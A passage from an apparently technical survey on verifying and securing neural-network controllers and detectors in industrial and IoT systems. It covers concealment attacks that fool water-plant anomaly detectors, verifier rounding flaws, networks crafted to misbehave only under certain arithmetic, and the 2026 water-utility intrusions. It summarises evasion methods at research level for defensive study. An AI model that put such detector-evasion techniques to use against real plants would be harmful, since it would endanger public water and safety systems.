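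Global specifications can extend further, to new kinds of attack, if an expert knows what these will have in common with the old ones. Flood and colleagues trained a network on denial-of-service attacks alone and tested it on password guessing. Its F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.89 when it was trained with the specifications, compared with 0.45 and 0.49 for ordinary training. Training with the specifications had taught the network to look for many connections opened in quick succession, a pattern found in both kinds of attack but not in a single forged command to a valve.

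A robustness score also depends heavily on the assumed attacker. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking to Zaro's on IoT traffic. Its random forest lost 73 percentage points of accuracy under the smallest perturbation, while a convolutional network kept 95.5%. Its features include connection identifiers and timestamps, which Zaro removed. Zaro's attacker also could not change the server's replies or the protocol flags. These differences may explain much of the disagreement, since the trees may rely on features that Zaro's attacker cannot change.

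Training against attacks can also produce impressive scores without any proof. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), an ensemble trained on perturbed examples reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 41% to 3%. However, the attacks were designed against a different network, and an attacker who targeted the ensemble directly might do better.

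### Hiding an attack from a process detector

Many process detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the plant's readings and then reconstructs them. It trains on normal operation, so it reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies how an attacker who is already disturbing the process could keep this error small. The experiments used a simulated water network with 43 sensor channels and data from 82 sensors in WADI, a real water distribution testbed in Singapore.

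Without concealment, the detector flagged 68% of the time steps under attack in the WADI data. An attacker who knew the detector reduced this to 12% by altering the readings of four sensors. Another attacker, who knew only that the detector used deep learning, trained a second autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. This attacker reduced the figure to 31% with control of all the sensors.

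Replaying old readings worked well only when the attacker had access to nearly all channels. In the simulated network, replaying fewer than 95% of the channels triggered more alarms than no concealment, because the old readings did not match the current ones. In a live test on WADI, the detector detected four of five manipulations without concealment and none with it. The autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings.

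Newer work supports the same point with other attacks. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites an attack by Zizzo and colleagues that hid real attacks on the Secure Water Treatment testbed by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. The attack in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) learns linear relations that normal readings satisfy, then changes the readings while preserving those relations, much as false data can escape detection in a power grid by satisfying the grid's equations. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on data from the same testbed and 25.6% on WADI.

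An attacker's false signals may not need to be physically plausible to evade a detector. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested four published detectors with false signals that violate physical properties of the plant, and three were vulnerable. Explicit physical rules would catch such signals, but they miss other attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) checks nine physical relations among the readings, and only 20 of 35 labelled attacks on the water treatment testbed violated any of them.

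These attackers all change values, whereas the attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) changes only the times at which observations reach the detector. A certificate that covers bounded changes to each value, but assumes the order and timing are correct, would not cover this attack.

### From an alarm to a safe plant

Even a perfect detector only raises an alarm. This leads to a safety guarantee if the alarm comes within a proved maximum delay, that delay is shorter than the time the plant needs to become unsafe, and the response works. The response also needs time. Let D be the longest possible delay before the alarm and R the time until the response takes effect, both in time steps. Let K(x) be the longest that an attack starting in state x can last if the response is still to keep the plant safe. The condition is

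D + R ≤ K(x) for every state x in which an attack can start.

None of the detectors above has a proved D. A detector that flags 68% of time steps may raise its first alarm immediately or only after the damage is done. The detector tested live on WADI used five minutes of readings at a time, which reduces false alarms but can delay real ones. A traffic detector that reads ten packets may have to wait for the tenth, which the attacker can send late. No useful D exists for the hidden attacks that no detector can reliably distinguish from normal operation.

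The engine with the cooling system shows how hard the condition is to meet. It heats by up to 1.4 degrees per slot, may cool by as little as 0.6, and becomes unsafe after five consecutive slots above 9.9 degrees. In the dropped-command attack that Lanotte and colleagues analysed, the alarm comes one slot too late, and the response also fails.

Suppose that a better design responds to an alarm by switching the controller to a second thermometer and a second command link, neither of which the attacker can reach. Consider attacks that keep the coolant off, either by hiding the heat or by dropping commands. The engine can still recover if it is no hotter than 10.3 degrees in the last slot that the attacker spoils. In the worst case its temperature then runs 10.3, 11.7, 11.1, 10.5, 9.9, with only four slots above the limit. An attack that starts at temperature T, up to 10.3 degrees, can therefore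 last for

K = ⌊(10.3 − T) / 1.4⌋ + 1 slots,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Above 10.3 degrees, K is 0.

| Temperature when the attack starts | Slots until the engine can be unsafe | Slots allowed for alarm and response (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 11.5 | 4 | 0 |

The first row agrees with the proof that a lowered reading is harmless for eight slots but not for nine. The allowed delay shrinks near 10 degrees because the engine crosses the limit sooner but takes just as long to cool down again. At 11.5 degrees, the hottest that a healthy engine gets, it has already spent one slot above 9.9. If cooling starts immediately, the engine drops below the limit with one slot to spare. If cooling starts one slot late, the temperatures are 10.1, 11.5, 12.9, 12.3 and 11.7, and the engine becomes unsafe four slots after the attack starts.

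A faster detector cannot fix this design, because the condition has to hold for every starting state. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that if a detector checks for danger only at the edge of the safe set, any delay in the response breaks safety. It proposes checking at a boundary further inside. For the engine, this means starting to cool earlier. With a threshold of 8 degrees instead of 10, the engine can tolerate one spoiled slot from any normal state, and with 7.2 degrees it can tolerate two. With a threshold much below 7 degrees, five slots of cooling could take the temperature below zero and halt the engine. The system also can't switch on the coolant at every alarm, because a false alarm at 5 degrees could overcool a healthy engine and halt it.

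*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates a conservative limit on how long a plant can be under a stealthy attack and stay safe, then designs the response around that limit. It leaves missed and late detection of other attacks to future work. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) treats the detection time as random, which in general gives a probability of staying safe instead of a guarantee. But its method also resets the controller after a fixed time, even if no alarm has sounded. If the reset removes the attacker, it limits how long even an undetected attack can last. The engine with a threshold of 7.2 degrees would need a reset at least every two slots, and each reset would have to keep the attacker out long enough for the engine to cool.

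## Why a proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs

The proofs about neural controllers and detectors treat a network as a function on real numbers. A device stores each value in a limited number of bits and rounds as it calculates, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and NNV all assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations.

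### The order of additions

Most networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format (float64) keeps 53 binary digits and the 32-bit format (float32) keeps 24. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), use this sum to show what can go wrong:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A float64 program that works from left to right gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits, one more than float64 can hold, and rounds to 2⁵³. A program that subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1 gets 1. The result also depends on the precision used. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in float64 and 0 in float32.

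A neuron adds up one product for each of its inputs, and the order of the additions depends on the software and hardware. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million orders. ONNX, the file format of the verification competition's networks, does not prescribe an order, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out. A graphics processor splits a sum among many threads and may combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

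### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the real-valued network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the program can produce in its deployment environment, meaning its hardware, number format and order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval bounds and their refinements, on which most verifiers rely.

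The sum above shows why. A careful interval verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Working from left to right, it gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains both possible answers. If it subtracts first, it gets [1, 1]. That interval is theoretically sound because it contains the exact answer, but it excludes the 0 that a program working from left to right returns. Linear bounds can fail in the same way, because the two large terms cancel to leave exactly 1.

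Interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the program, since each rounded result then lies between the rounded-down and rounded-up values. But this guarantee covers only that order. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

They also built networks that misbehave only in certain environments. Broadly, part of such a network has no effect in exact arithmetic but changes the classification under a particular precision or order of operations. The verifier analyses the exact version, so it misses the problem, and tests on a different computer may miss it too. Because the environment triggers the change, the attacker does not need to send a special input. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including several well-known ones.

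### Faults in the verifiers themselves

Some earlier attacks relied on errors in the verifier's calculations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) built networks that exploited rounding errors in the optimisation solver behind one verifier. Sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this fault. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found counterexamples for two verifiers by searching for inputs at almost exactly the certified distance from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the result. This work is closer to the deployment problem, because the network's own rounding can cause such failures.

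Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change with its input. The certifier certifies an input as robust if the winning class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant for that pair of classes and ε is the largest change to the input.

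The program added a tiny number at one step to avoid dividing by zero, which made it underestimate L for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier while doubling those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

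Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a specification. It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding in the certifier cannot invalidate a certificate. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs. But the Dafny specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers, so the proof rules out mistakes in the certifier but does not cover rounding in the network, as they acknowledge.

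### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Murray then looked for false certificates from this verified certifier. For three normally trained image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Standard tests of these networks use values from 0.14 to 0.3, and a search through ordinary 8-bit images found none at those values.

Murray next altered each network by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the Lipschitz constants did not change. But the rounding errors became so large that the search refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks at the standard values of ε. On the worst network, the refuted certificates covered 7.9% of all certified images. The search can miss invalid certificates, so the true counts may be higher.

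### Leaving a margin for rounding

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead for the winning class:

lead − Lε − E > 0

Here E is an upper bound on the combined effect of rounding at the original input and at any input within ε of it. The bound holds for any order of additions, and the method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The new certifier rejects all the false certificates found in the search. It certifies nothing for the altered networks at the standard values of ε.

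The drop in the certified share of test images depends on the task. The share falls only from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for the colour photographs. Comparing the network with a float64 run before deployment raises the share for the photographs to 32.95%. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, and the theory does not cover processors that fuse operations or use special routines.

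Murray also counts a few older verifiers, such as ERAN, as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues concluded that no verifier they knew of was practically sound. In Murray's tests, ERAN's float32 mode verified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of the five networks.

A controller can have a margin for rounding too. The car in the crosswind stays on the road if its network deviates from a simple steering rule by less than 1.25. Suppose the network has one layer of ten hidden neurons and no weight or bias larger than 1. Rounding in float32 then changes the output by less than 0.0001, whatever the order of the additions, so it is enough to prove that the exact network deviates by less than 1.2499. The rounding errors can't build up over time, because the proof allows the full deviation at every step.

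*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) includes such errors in safety proofs written in differential dynamic logic, the logic used earlier to measure safety margins. It models the system as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs sensing, actuation and computation. A single proof of this kind could cover both rounding and a bounded sensor attack.

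### Fixed-point arithmetic on small processors

Many small IoT processors lack floating-point hardware and use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole multiple of a small unit such as 1/256. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) notes that fixed-point arithmetic has predictable chip area, delay and power use. Fixed-point arithmetic also removes the problem with the order of additions, because adding whole multiples of the same unit is exact unless the result overflows. Only the stored values and the products need rounding.

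*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the resulting error neuron by neuron. For the car's network, rounding every reading, weight, bias and product to the nearest unit changes the output by at most about 100 units. With units of 1/256, that limit is about 0.39, so the exact network must stay within about 0.86 of the rule instead of 1.25. With units of 1/65,536, the limit is about 0.0015.

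Overflow is a more serious risk. A 16-bit number in units of 1/256 can hold values from −128 to just under 128. On many processors, a sum of 128.25 wraps around to −127.75, which could turn a hard left into a hard right. A proof therefore has to bound every intermediate sum as well as the output. In the car's network, no sum exceeds about 76, so overflow can't occur.

Designers of conventional controllers already have tools for this. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes a method that generates a controller, checks that it is safe under finite precision, and tries again if the check fails. For neural controllers, safety and numerical precision have often been handled separately. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that safety proofs assume real arithmetic, while methods for generating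 accurate fixed-point code assume that the network is already safe.

### Verifying the code or fixing its order

Another approach is to translate the network into C and verify the code with its actual number format and order of operations. This can reveal faults that don't occur in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function x / (1 + |x|) should never decrease as x increases, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

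Software verifiers are not ready for whole controllers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 problems, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, they solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong answers on 3%. CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong answers. The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers but only 3% of those on networks trained for control tasks such as balancing a pole. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems with ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

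These tools check source code, so the result applies to the chip only if the compiler preserves the arithmetic. Some optimisation settings let the compiler reorder additions or fuse a multiplication with an addition.

Fixing the order of operations is easier on a small device than on a graphics processor. A single-core microcontroller normally runs the same compiled loop in the same order every time, so an interval verifier that follows this order can give practically sound bounds. A graphics processor would run more slowly if it had to add in a fixed order. On either device, a new compiler or an updated library can change the order, and the developer then has to check the bounds again.

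For small IoT controllers, fixed-point code with a proved error bound and a safety margin is the most practical choice. A formally verified certifier is useful for checking classifiers, such as intrusion detectors. Computing the Lipschitz constants it needs takes a lot of computation, but this can be done on a larger computer before deployment.

### Compressing a network after verification

Besides rounding during execution, changes made to fit a network onto a small device can make it differ from the verified one. Developers often quantise the network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or prune it by deleting weights that seem unimportant. Either step produces a new network that the original proof does not cover.

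The change can be much larger than ordinary rounding error. If a developer deletes a weight of 0.05 from each of the ten hidden neurons in the car's network, the output can change by up to 10 × 0.05 × 3.25 ≈ 1.6, more than the allowance of 1.25. Average accuracy on test data may hardly change, because the output changes this much only when all ten effects add up.

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) shows how to bound the most that compression can change a network's output. A designer can subtract this bound from the margin proved for the original network. Compressing the network first and verifying the compressed version is usually simpler. The Vehicle language stores a fingerprint of the network with some proofs. Compression changes the fingerprint, so a designer can detect that a proof was made for the original network.

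### When the difference matters

For a small controller that its users trained themselves, rounding is a minor problem if the margin is wide. Errors in the plant model are likely to be far larger than 0.0001. The software-verification study offers some evidence that ordinary networks behave similarly in both kinds of arithmetic. When competition networks with known failures were translated into C, the failures still occurred for 206 of 208 properties. This shows that failures usually persist after translation, but the study did not test whether proofs still hold.

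Even a small controller can satisfy a proof's conditions by only a small margin. Near the target, rounding can break the condition in the drone's stability proofs, just as a small false reading can. On a real device, such a proof can usually guarantee no more than that the drone settles close to the target.

An untrusted supplier can choose weights that make a network's rounding errors large while leaving its accuracy, Lipschitz constants and real-valued proofs almost unchanged. The user should therefore calculate a rounding bound from the weights received and reject the network if the bound exceeds the margin. For example, adding a constant of one million to each hidden neuron of the car's network and cancelling it in the output layer would raise the float32 bound from less than 0.0001 to more than 5. Testing the network on the actual device is also worthwhile but can't replace the bound.

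For some controllers, a run-time check can remove the need to trust the network, much as monitors do for industrial controllers. The car's specification depends only on two readings and the command, so a few lines of code can keep each command within 1.25 of the steering rule and replace any output that is not a valid number. The specification then holds for any network in any environment, provided those lines work correctly. No check this simple exists for networks that take camera images as input.

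## Why real plants and attackers depart from the model

A developer can bound rounding errors with arithmetic, but only evidence about the real system can support the other assumptions behind a proof. These assumptions concern things outside the computer: which devices an attacker can reach, how far a sensor reading can be from the true value, how the plant's state changes, and who sent a message. The attacks on American water utilities in 2026 provide some of this evidence because government agencies published what the intruders changed.

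### The 2026 attacks on water utilities

The most detailed account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, updated 22 July), by the FBI, CISA and other US agencies. It describes a group that had been disrupting controllers at water, energy and local government sites since at least March. The group reached the controllers over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software, copied their control programs, and changed or deleted parts of those programs. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning to the operators. At one site, the intruders kept the ordinary control logic but added code that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. They also falsified the values on operators' screens.

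The intrusions that began on 27 July were mostly simpler. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) covers incidents at utilities in at least seven states. The intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which stopped operators from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. One organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

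Later counts were higher. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* puts the number of states at a dozen or more, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports the agency's count of more than 100 exposed systems targeted that month. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota, where, according to TechRadar, the attack hit the technology that runs pumps, wells, water towers and wastewater lift stations. In the town of Braham, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump was not working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). But the state's IT agency knew of no active requests for residents to change how they used their drinking water (Fortune, 2026).

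The agencies attribute the campaign since March to a group affiliated with Iran, but the evidence linking Iran to the July lockouts is weaker. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attack, according to officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Volz and Londoño (2026), in *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, reported that this assessment was preliminary and that the hackers might have been posing as Iranians, though former intelligence officials thought that unlikely. The public notices of 30 July name no culprit, and *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) noted on 4 August that the federal government had not officially confirmed one. President Trump rejected the theory that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota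 (Schneier on Security, *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026). On 20 August, Jones still described the Iranian link as suspected.

At the end of November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) described a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes it to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group used to deface operators' screens and now manipulates safety controls. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reported this as a new campaign on 4 December. It may partly overlap with the campaign under way since March, because Unit 42 draws on the agencies' findings, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned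 servers to hit water PLCs* (2026).

### Which attack class covers a locked or rewritten controller

A lockout resembles an attack class that the process calculus can express, in which the attacker drops every message on certain links from some moment on. Whether it does physical harm depends on whether the feedback loop crosses the network. If the water tank's controller sits beside the tank with its own sensor and valve, it can keep the level safe while the operators see nothing. If the controller's commands have to cross the network and the valve keeps its last setting, a tank whose level is just under 91 cm and rising can overflow in four steps. The FBI and EPA similarly found that the damage depended on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

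Manual operation also affects the condition from the section on detectors, that the delay before an alarm plus the time to respond must not exceed the time the plant can survive under attack. Operators who can't log in know quickly that something is wrong, but they may now have to drive to a pumping station to respond, which takes far longer than sending a command.

Attacks that rewrite the controller's logic fit the models less well. In the calculus of Lanotte and colleagues, the attacker tampers with sensors and actuators while the controller's program stays unchanged. But the plant responds only to commands, so a rewritten controller has the same physical effect as an attacker who drops every command and forges another in its place. The calculus includes that class of attack, but neither the tank nor the engine tolerates it. The definition of tolerance also does not cover attacks that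 only silence alarms, which were part of what happened in 2026.

The closest match is the group's later work on runtime enforcement, which assumes malware inside the controller and puts a monitor on a separate device. The monitor would have worked here only if the intruders could not reach it and its description of correct behaviour included the safety limits they overrode.

A proof about a neural controller gives no protection if an intruder replaces the neural network, because the proof applies only to the original. A stored fingerprint of the verified neural network reveals the swap only if someone compares it with what is on the device. The FBI and EPA recommend the same check for conventional controllers, comparing the running program with a known good copy. They also recommend turning the physical switch on the controller to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. With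 the switch in that position, it is reasonable to assume in a proof that nobody rewrites the program over the network.

The attacks also cast doubt on how designers choose an attack class, which lists the devices an attacker may touch. CISA warned that the intruders' targets included cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and may not have documented. Designers can't list modems they don't know about, so the class may be incomplete. They also can't assume that an attacker will capture only a few devices. The FBI and EPA noted that contractors may set up many customers' networks in the same way, so an attack that works on one may work on the rest.

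### False signals that enter through the sensor

Some attackers never touch the network. Sound can shake the tiny moving mass inside an accelerometer, and a wire between a thermometer and its amplifier can pick up radio waves like an antenna. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, put such attacks into one model. They treat a sensor as a chain of stages, such as a transducer, an amplifier, a filter and a converter to digital numbers. Each stage has a transfer function f, which engineers already use to describe how its output depends on its input, and the model adds an adversarial signal a at each stage. For three stages, in outline:

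y = f₃( f₂( f₁(x + a₁) + a₂ ) + a₃ )

The attacker has to get a signal into some stage, and the later stages have to turn it into a useful false reading. An imperfect amplifier can convert part of a fast oscillation into a steady shift, which remains after a later filter removes the oscillation. Suppose the amplifier turns a voltage v into v − 0.1v². An injected oscillation of amplitude A then lowers the average output by 0.1 × A²/2. If A is half a volt, the shift is 12.5 millivolts, which lowers the reading by 1.25 degrees if the thermometer produces 10 millivolts per degree.

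This gives the bound on a sensor attack a physical meaning. The cooling system in the section on safety margins tolerates readings up to 4 degrees too low, which for this circuit corresponds to an injected amplitude of up to about 0.9 volts. An engineer can try to keep the amplitude within that limit with shielding, and then test it. But the limit holds only if the transmitter is weak enough and far enough away, and the attacker chooses its power and distance.

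A physical attack can be weaker than the attack classes assume. For example, an attacker may be able to lower a sensor's reading but not raise it or set it to an arbitrary value. An attack can also be stronger than assumed, because one loudspeaker may affect every accelerometer on a circuit board. So three sensors of the same type in the same place may fail together, in which case taking their median would not help.

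### Plants that wear and change

The matrices or equations in a proof describe the plant on the day that somebody measured it. Pumps wear, drains clog, and maintenance crews fit replacement parts with slightly different properties. For the water tank, it is easy to work out how much change the proof allows. Let f be the number of centimetres that one filling step adds, which was originally 2, and let the attacker shift the reading by up to d. The controller may fill until the level is just under 91 + d, and the disturbance adds up to 0.5, so the tank stays safe if

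d + f ≤ 8.5

With f = 2, this gives the earlier limit of 6.5 cm for the attack. If the utility installs a stronger pump that adds 4 cm per step, the limit falls to 4.5 cm. Plant changes and attacks use up the same margin, so a designer who allots all of it to attacks has none left for wear. There is more room for change in the drain. The proof still holds if the drain loses three quarters of its capacity, because it needs to remove only 0.5 cm per step to cancel the worst disturbance.

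The engine with the cooling system has much less room, since its proof fails once the uncertainty grows by more than an eighth.

Drift also weakens detectors, because a worn valve and a slow attack can produce the same readings. If the detector keeps flagging the valve, the operators may raise its threshold or retrain it on recent data. If those data include an attack, the retrained detector learns to treat it as normal.

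Other errors come from dynamics the model omits, such as a valve that takes several seconds to close or a pressure wave that travels along a pipe. Learned controllers add a difficulty, because a team that trains one by reinforcement learning may have no plant equations to give a verifier. Conventional design usually starts from a model of the plant, while reinforcement learning can do without an explicit one, as Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) point out in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the team trained the controller in a simulator and used the same simulator for the proof, any error in its physics would carry over into the guarantee.

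### "Messages are authentic" is an assumption

Many guarantees assume that attackers can't forge messages because devices sign or encrypt what they send. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but it names no algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular industrial system is affected. Discoveries like these can suddenly invalidate an assumption that a proof depends on, even if the plant and controller haven't changed.

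For many industrial systems, the assumption was never true. Modbus, a protocol from the 1970s that is still common, has no authentication in its basic form. Replacing the cryptography in a controller can also take years, because controllers stay in service much longer than phones or laptops.

Sound cryptography would not stop several of the attacks in this section. A thermometer under radio interference signs its false readings just as it signs correct ones. An intruder who logs in with engineering software sends valid commands, and IntelFusions reports that such traffic could resemble authorised engineering work. An attacker who can't forge messages may still be able to delay or block them. A designer can test how much the safety guarantee depends on the keys by repeating the analysis with arbitrary values allowed on each link that cryptography protects. If the guarantee no longer holds,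 the link needs a second safeguard.

### Comparing the model with the plant

Conformance testing runs the model and the plant on the same inputs and compares their outputs. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) defines the two as (τ, ε)-close if each output value of either one is within ε of a value the other produces at most τ earlier or later. The time allowance matters because a valve that opens slightly late can briefly cause a large difference in value.

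A guarantee proved for the model also holds for a plant that is close to it, but with a looser bound. If the level in the model always stays below 93.5 cm and the real tank is close to the model with ε = 3, the real level stays below 96.5 cm. Safety proofs can also use a weaker relation, in which the model must allow everything the plant does but may allow more. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2019) compares this relation with several others. If a measured run leaves the model's reachable set, the engineer enlarges the disturbances allowed in the model and repeats the proof.

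Tests can reveal that ε is too small, but passing them doesn't prove that it is large enough. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps of the tank and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 cm. If the steps are independent, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a larger disturbance is below 0.3% per step. At one step per minute, that still allows up to about four larger disturbances a day. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. It goes out of date as the plant wears, and an attacker can wait for conditions that the engineer never tested.

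### Searching for violations

Falsification, which IoTSeer used for smart homes, usually treats the safety margin as a number and searches for inputs that make it negative. The search is difficult because there are so many cases to check. For example, a control program with four branches that runs ten times can take 4¹⁰ paths, about a million. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) reduces the work by ruling out whole groups of paths before the search begins.

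RampoNN first calculates the range of commands that each branch of the program can produce. A neural network trained on simulations predicts how the plant responds to those commands, and another network calculates the safety margin. Both use Bernstein polynomials in place of activation functions such as ReLU. A polynomial in Bernstein form lies between its smallest and largest coefficients on its interval, so bounds are quick to calculate. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for a partial path, all continuations of that path are safe and the tool discards them. A conventional falsifier, S-TaLiRo, then searches the paths that remain uncertain. It chooses a starting state and a signal to add to the controller's readings, so its search has the form of a sensor attack.

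Tsujio and colleagues tested this method on simulations of a water tank and a car engine, where it cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98.27%. S-TaLiRo alone reached its three-hour limit without finding the violations that need long sequences of steps. A version of the tool with ordinary ReLU networks also timed out, because its bounds were too loose to rule out much.

They also used the tool to repair an engine controller that is supposed to keep the car below 100 miles per hour or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The tool found a violation in the first version within 40 seconds. The second version added a safety mode above 80 miles per hour, and the tool took about a minute to find a violation in the logic that switches to that mode. It ran for 17 minutes on the third version and found no violation.

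That last result is not a proof. Tsujio and colleagues describe the tool, a falsifier, as sound but not complete, meaning that every violation it reports is real but it may miss some. The bounds also depend on the network that stands in for the plant, and they assume a given limit on that network's error. A more accurate network can give looser bounds. For the engine, the most accurate networks had an average squared error of about 0.0014, but the calculated set of reachable states was 18 to 20 times as large as the one found by sampling. A much smaller network gave a set only 2.4 times as large, but its error was 0.25.

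Learned controllers may make the search harder. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared eight simulated systems, each with a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. The learned versions had on average 25.7% more core building blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks. But these counts measure only model size, and a larger model is not necessarily harder to falsify.

### Monitors and backup controllers

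Another approach is to accept that the model may be wrong and check it while the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates monitors from models in differential dynamic logic. The monitor checks whether the verified model allows each observed step. The safety theorem applies to the real run as long as every step passes, and the system switches to a fallback action if one fails.

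*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) applies a similar idea to controllers that nobody can verify. In its Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant while a simple, verified one stands by. The system switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

In the water tank example, a neural network chooses the commands, and the backup drains the tank whenever the reading is above 96.5 cm. The sensor error is at most 1 cm, so the network can fill the tank only while the true level is at most 97.5 cm, and one more step raises it to at most 100 cm. The tank is therefore safe with any network, even a badly trained one. But this rule leaves no margin, so an attacker who lowers the reading by 1 cm can cause an overflow. To tolerate a shift of up to d cm, the designer has to lower the threshold by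 d cm.

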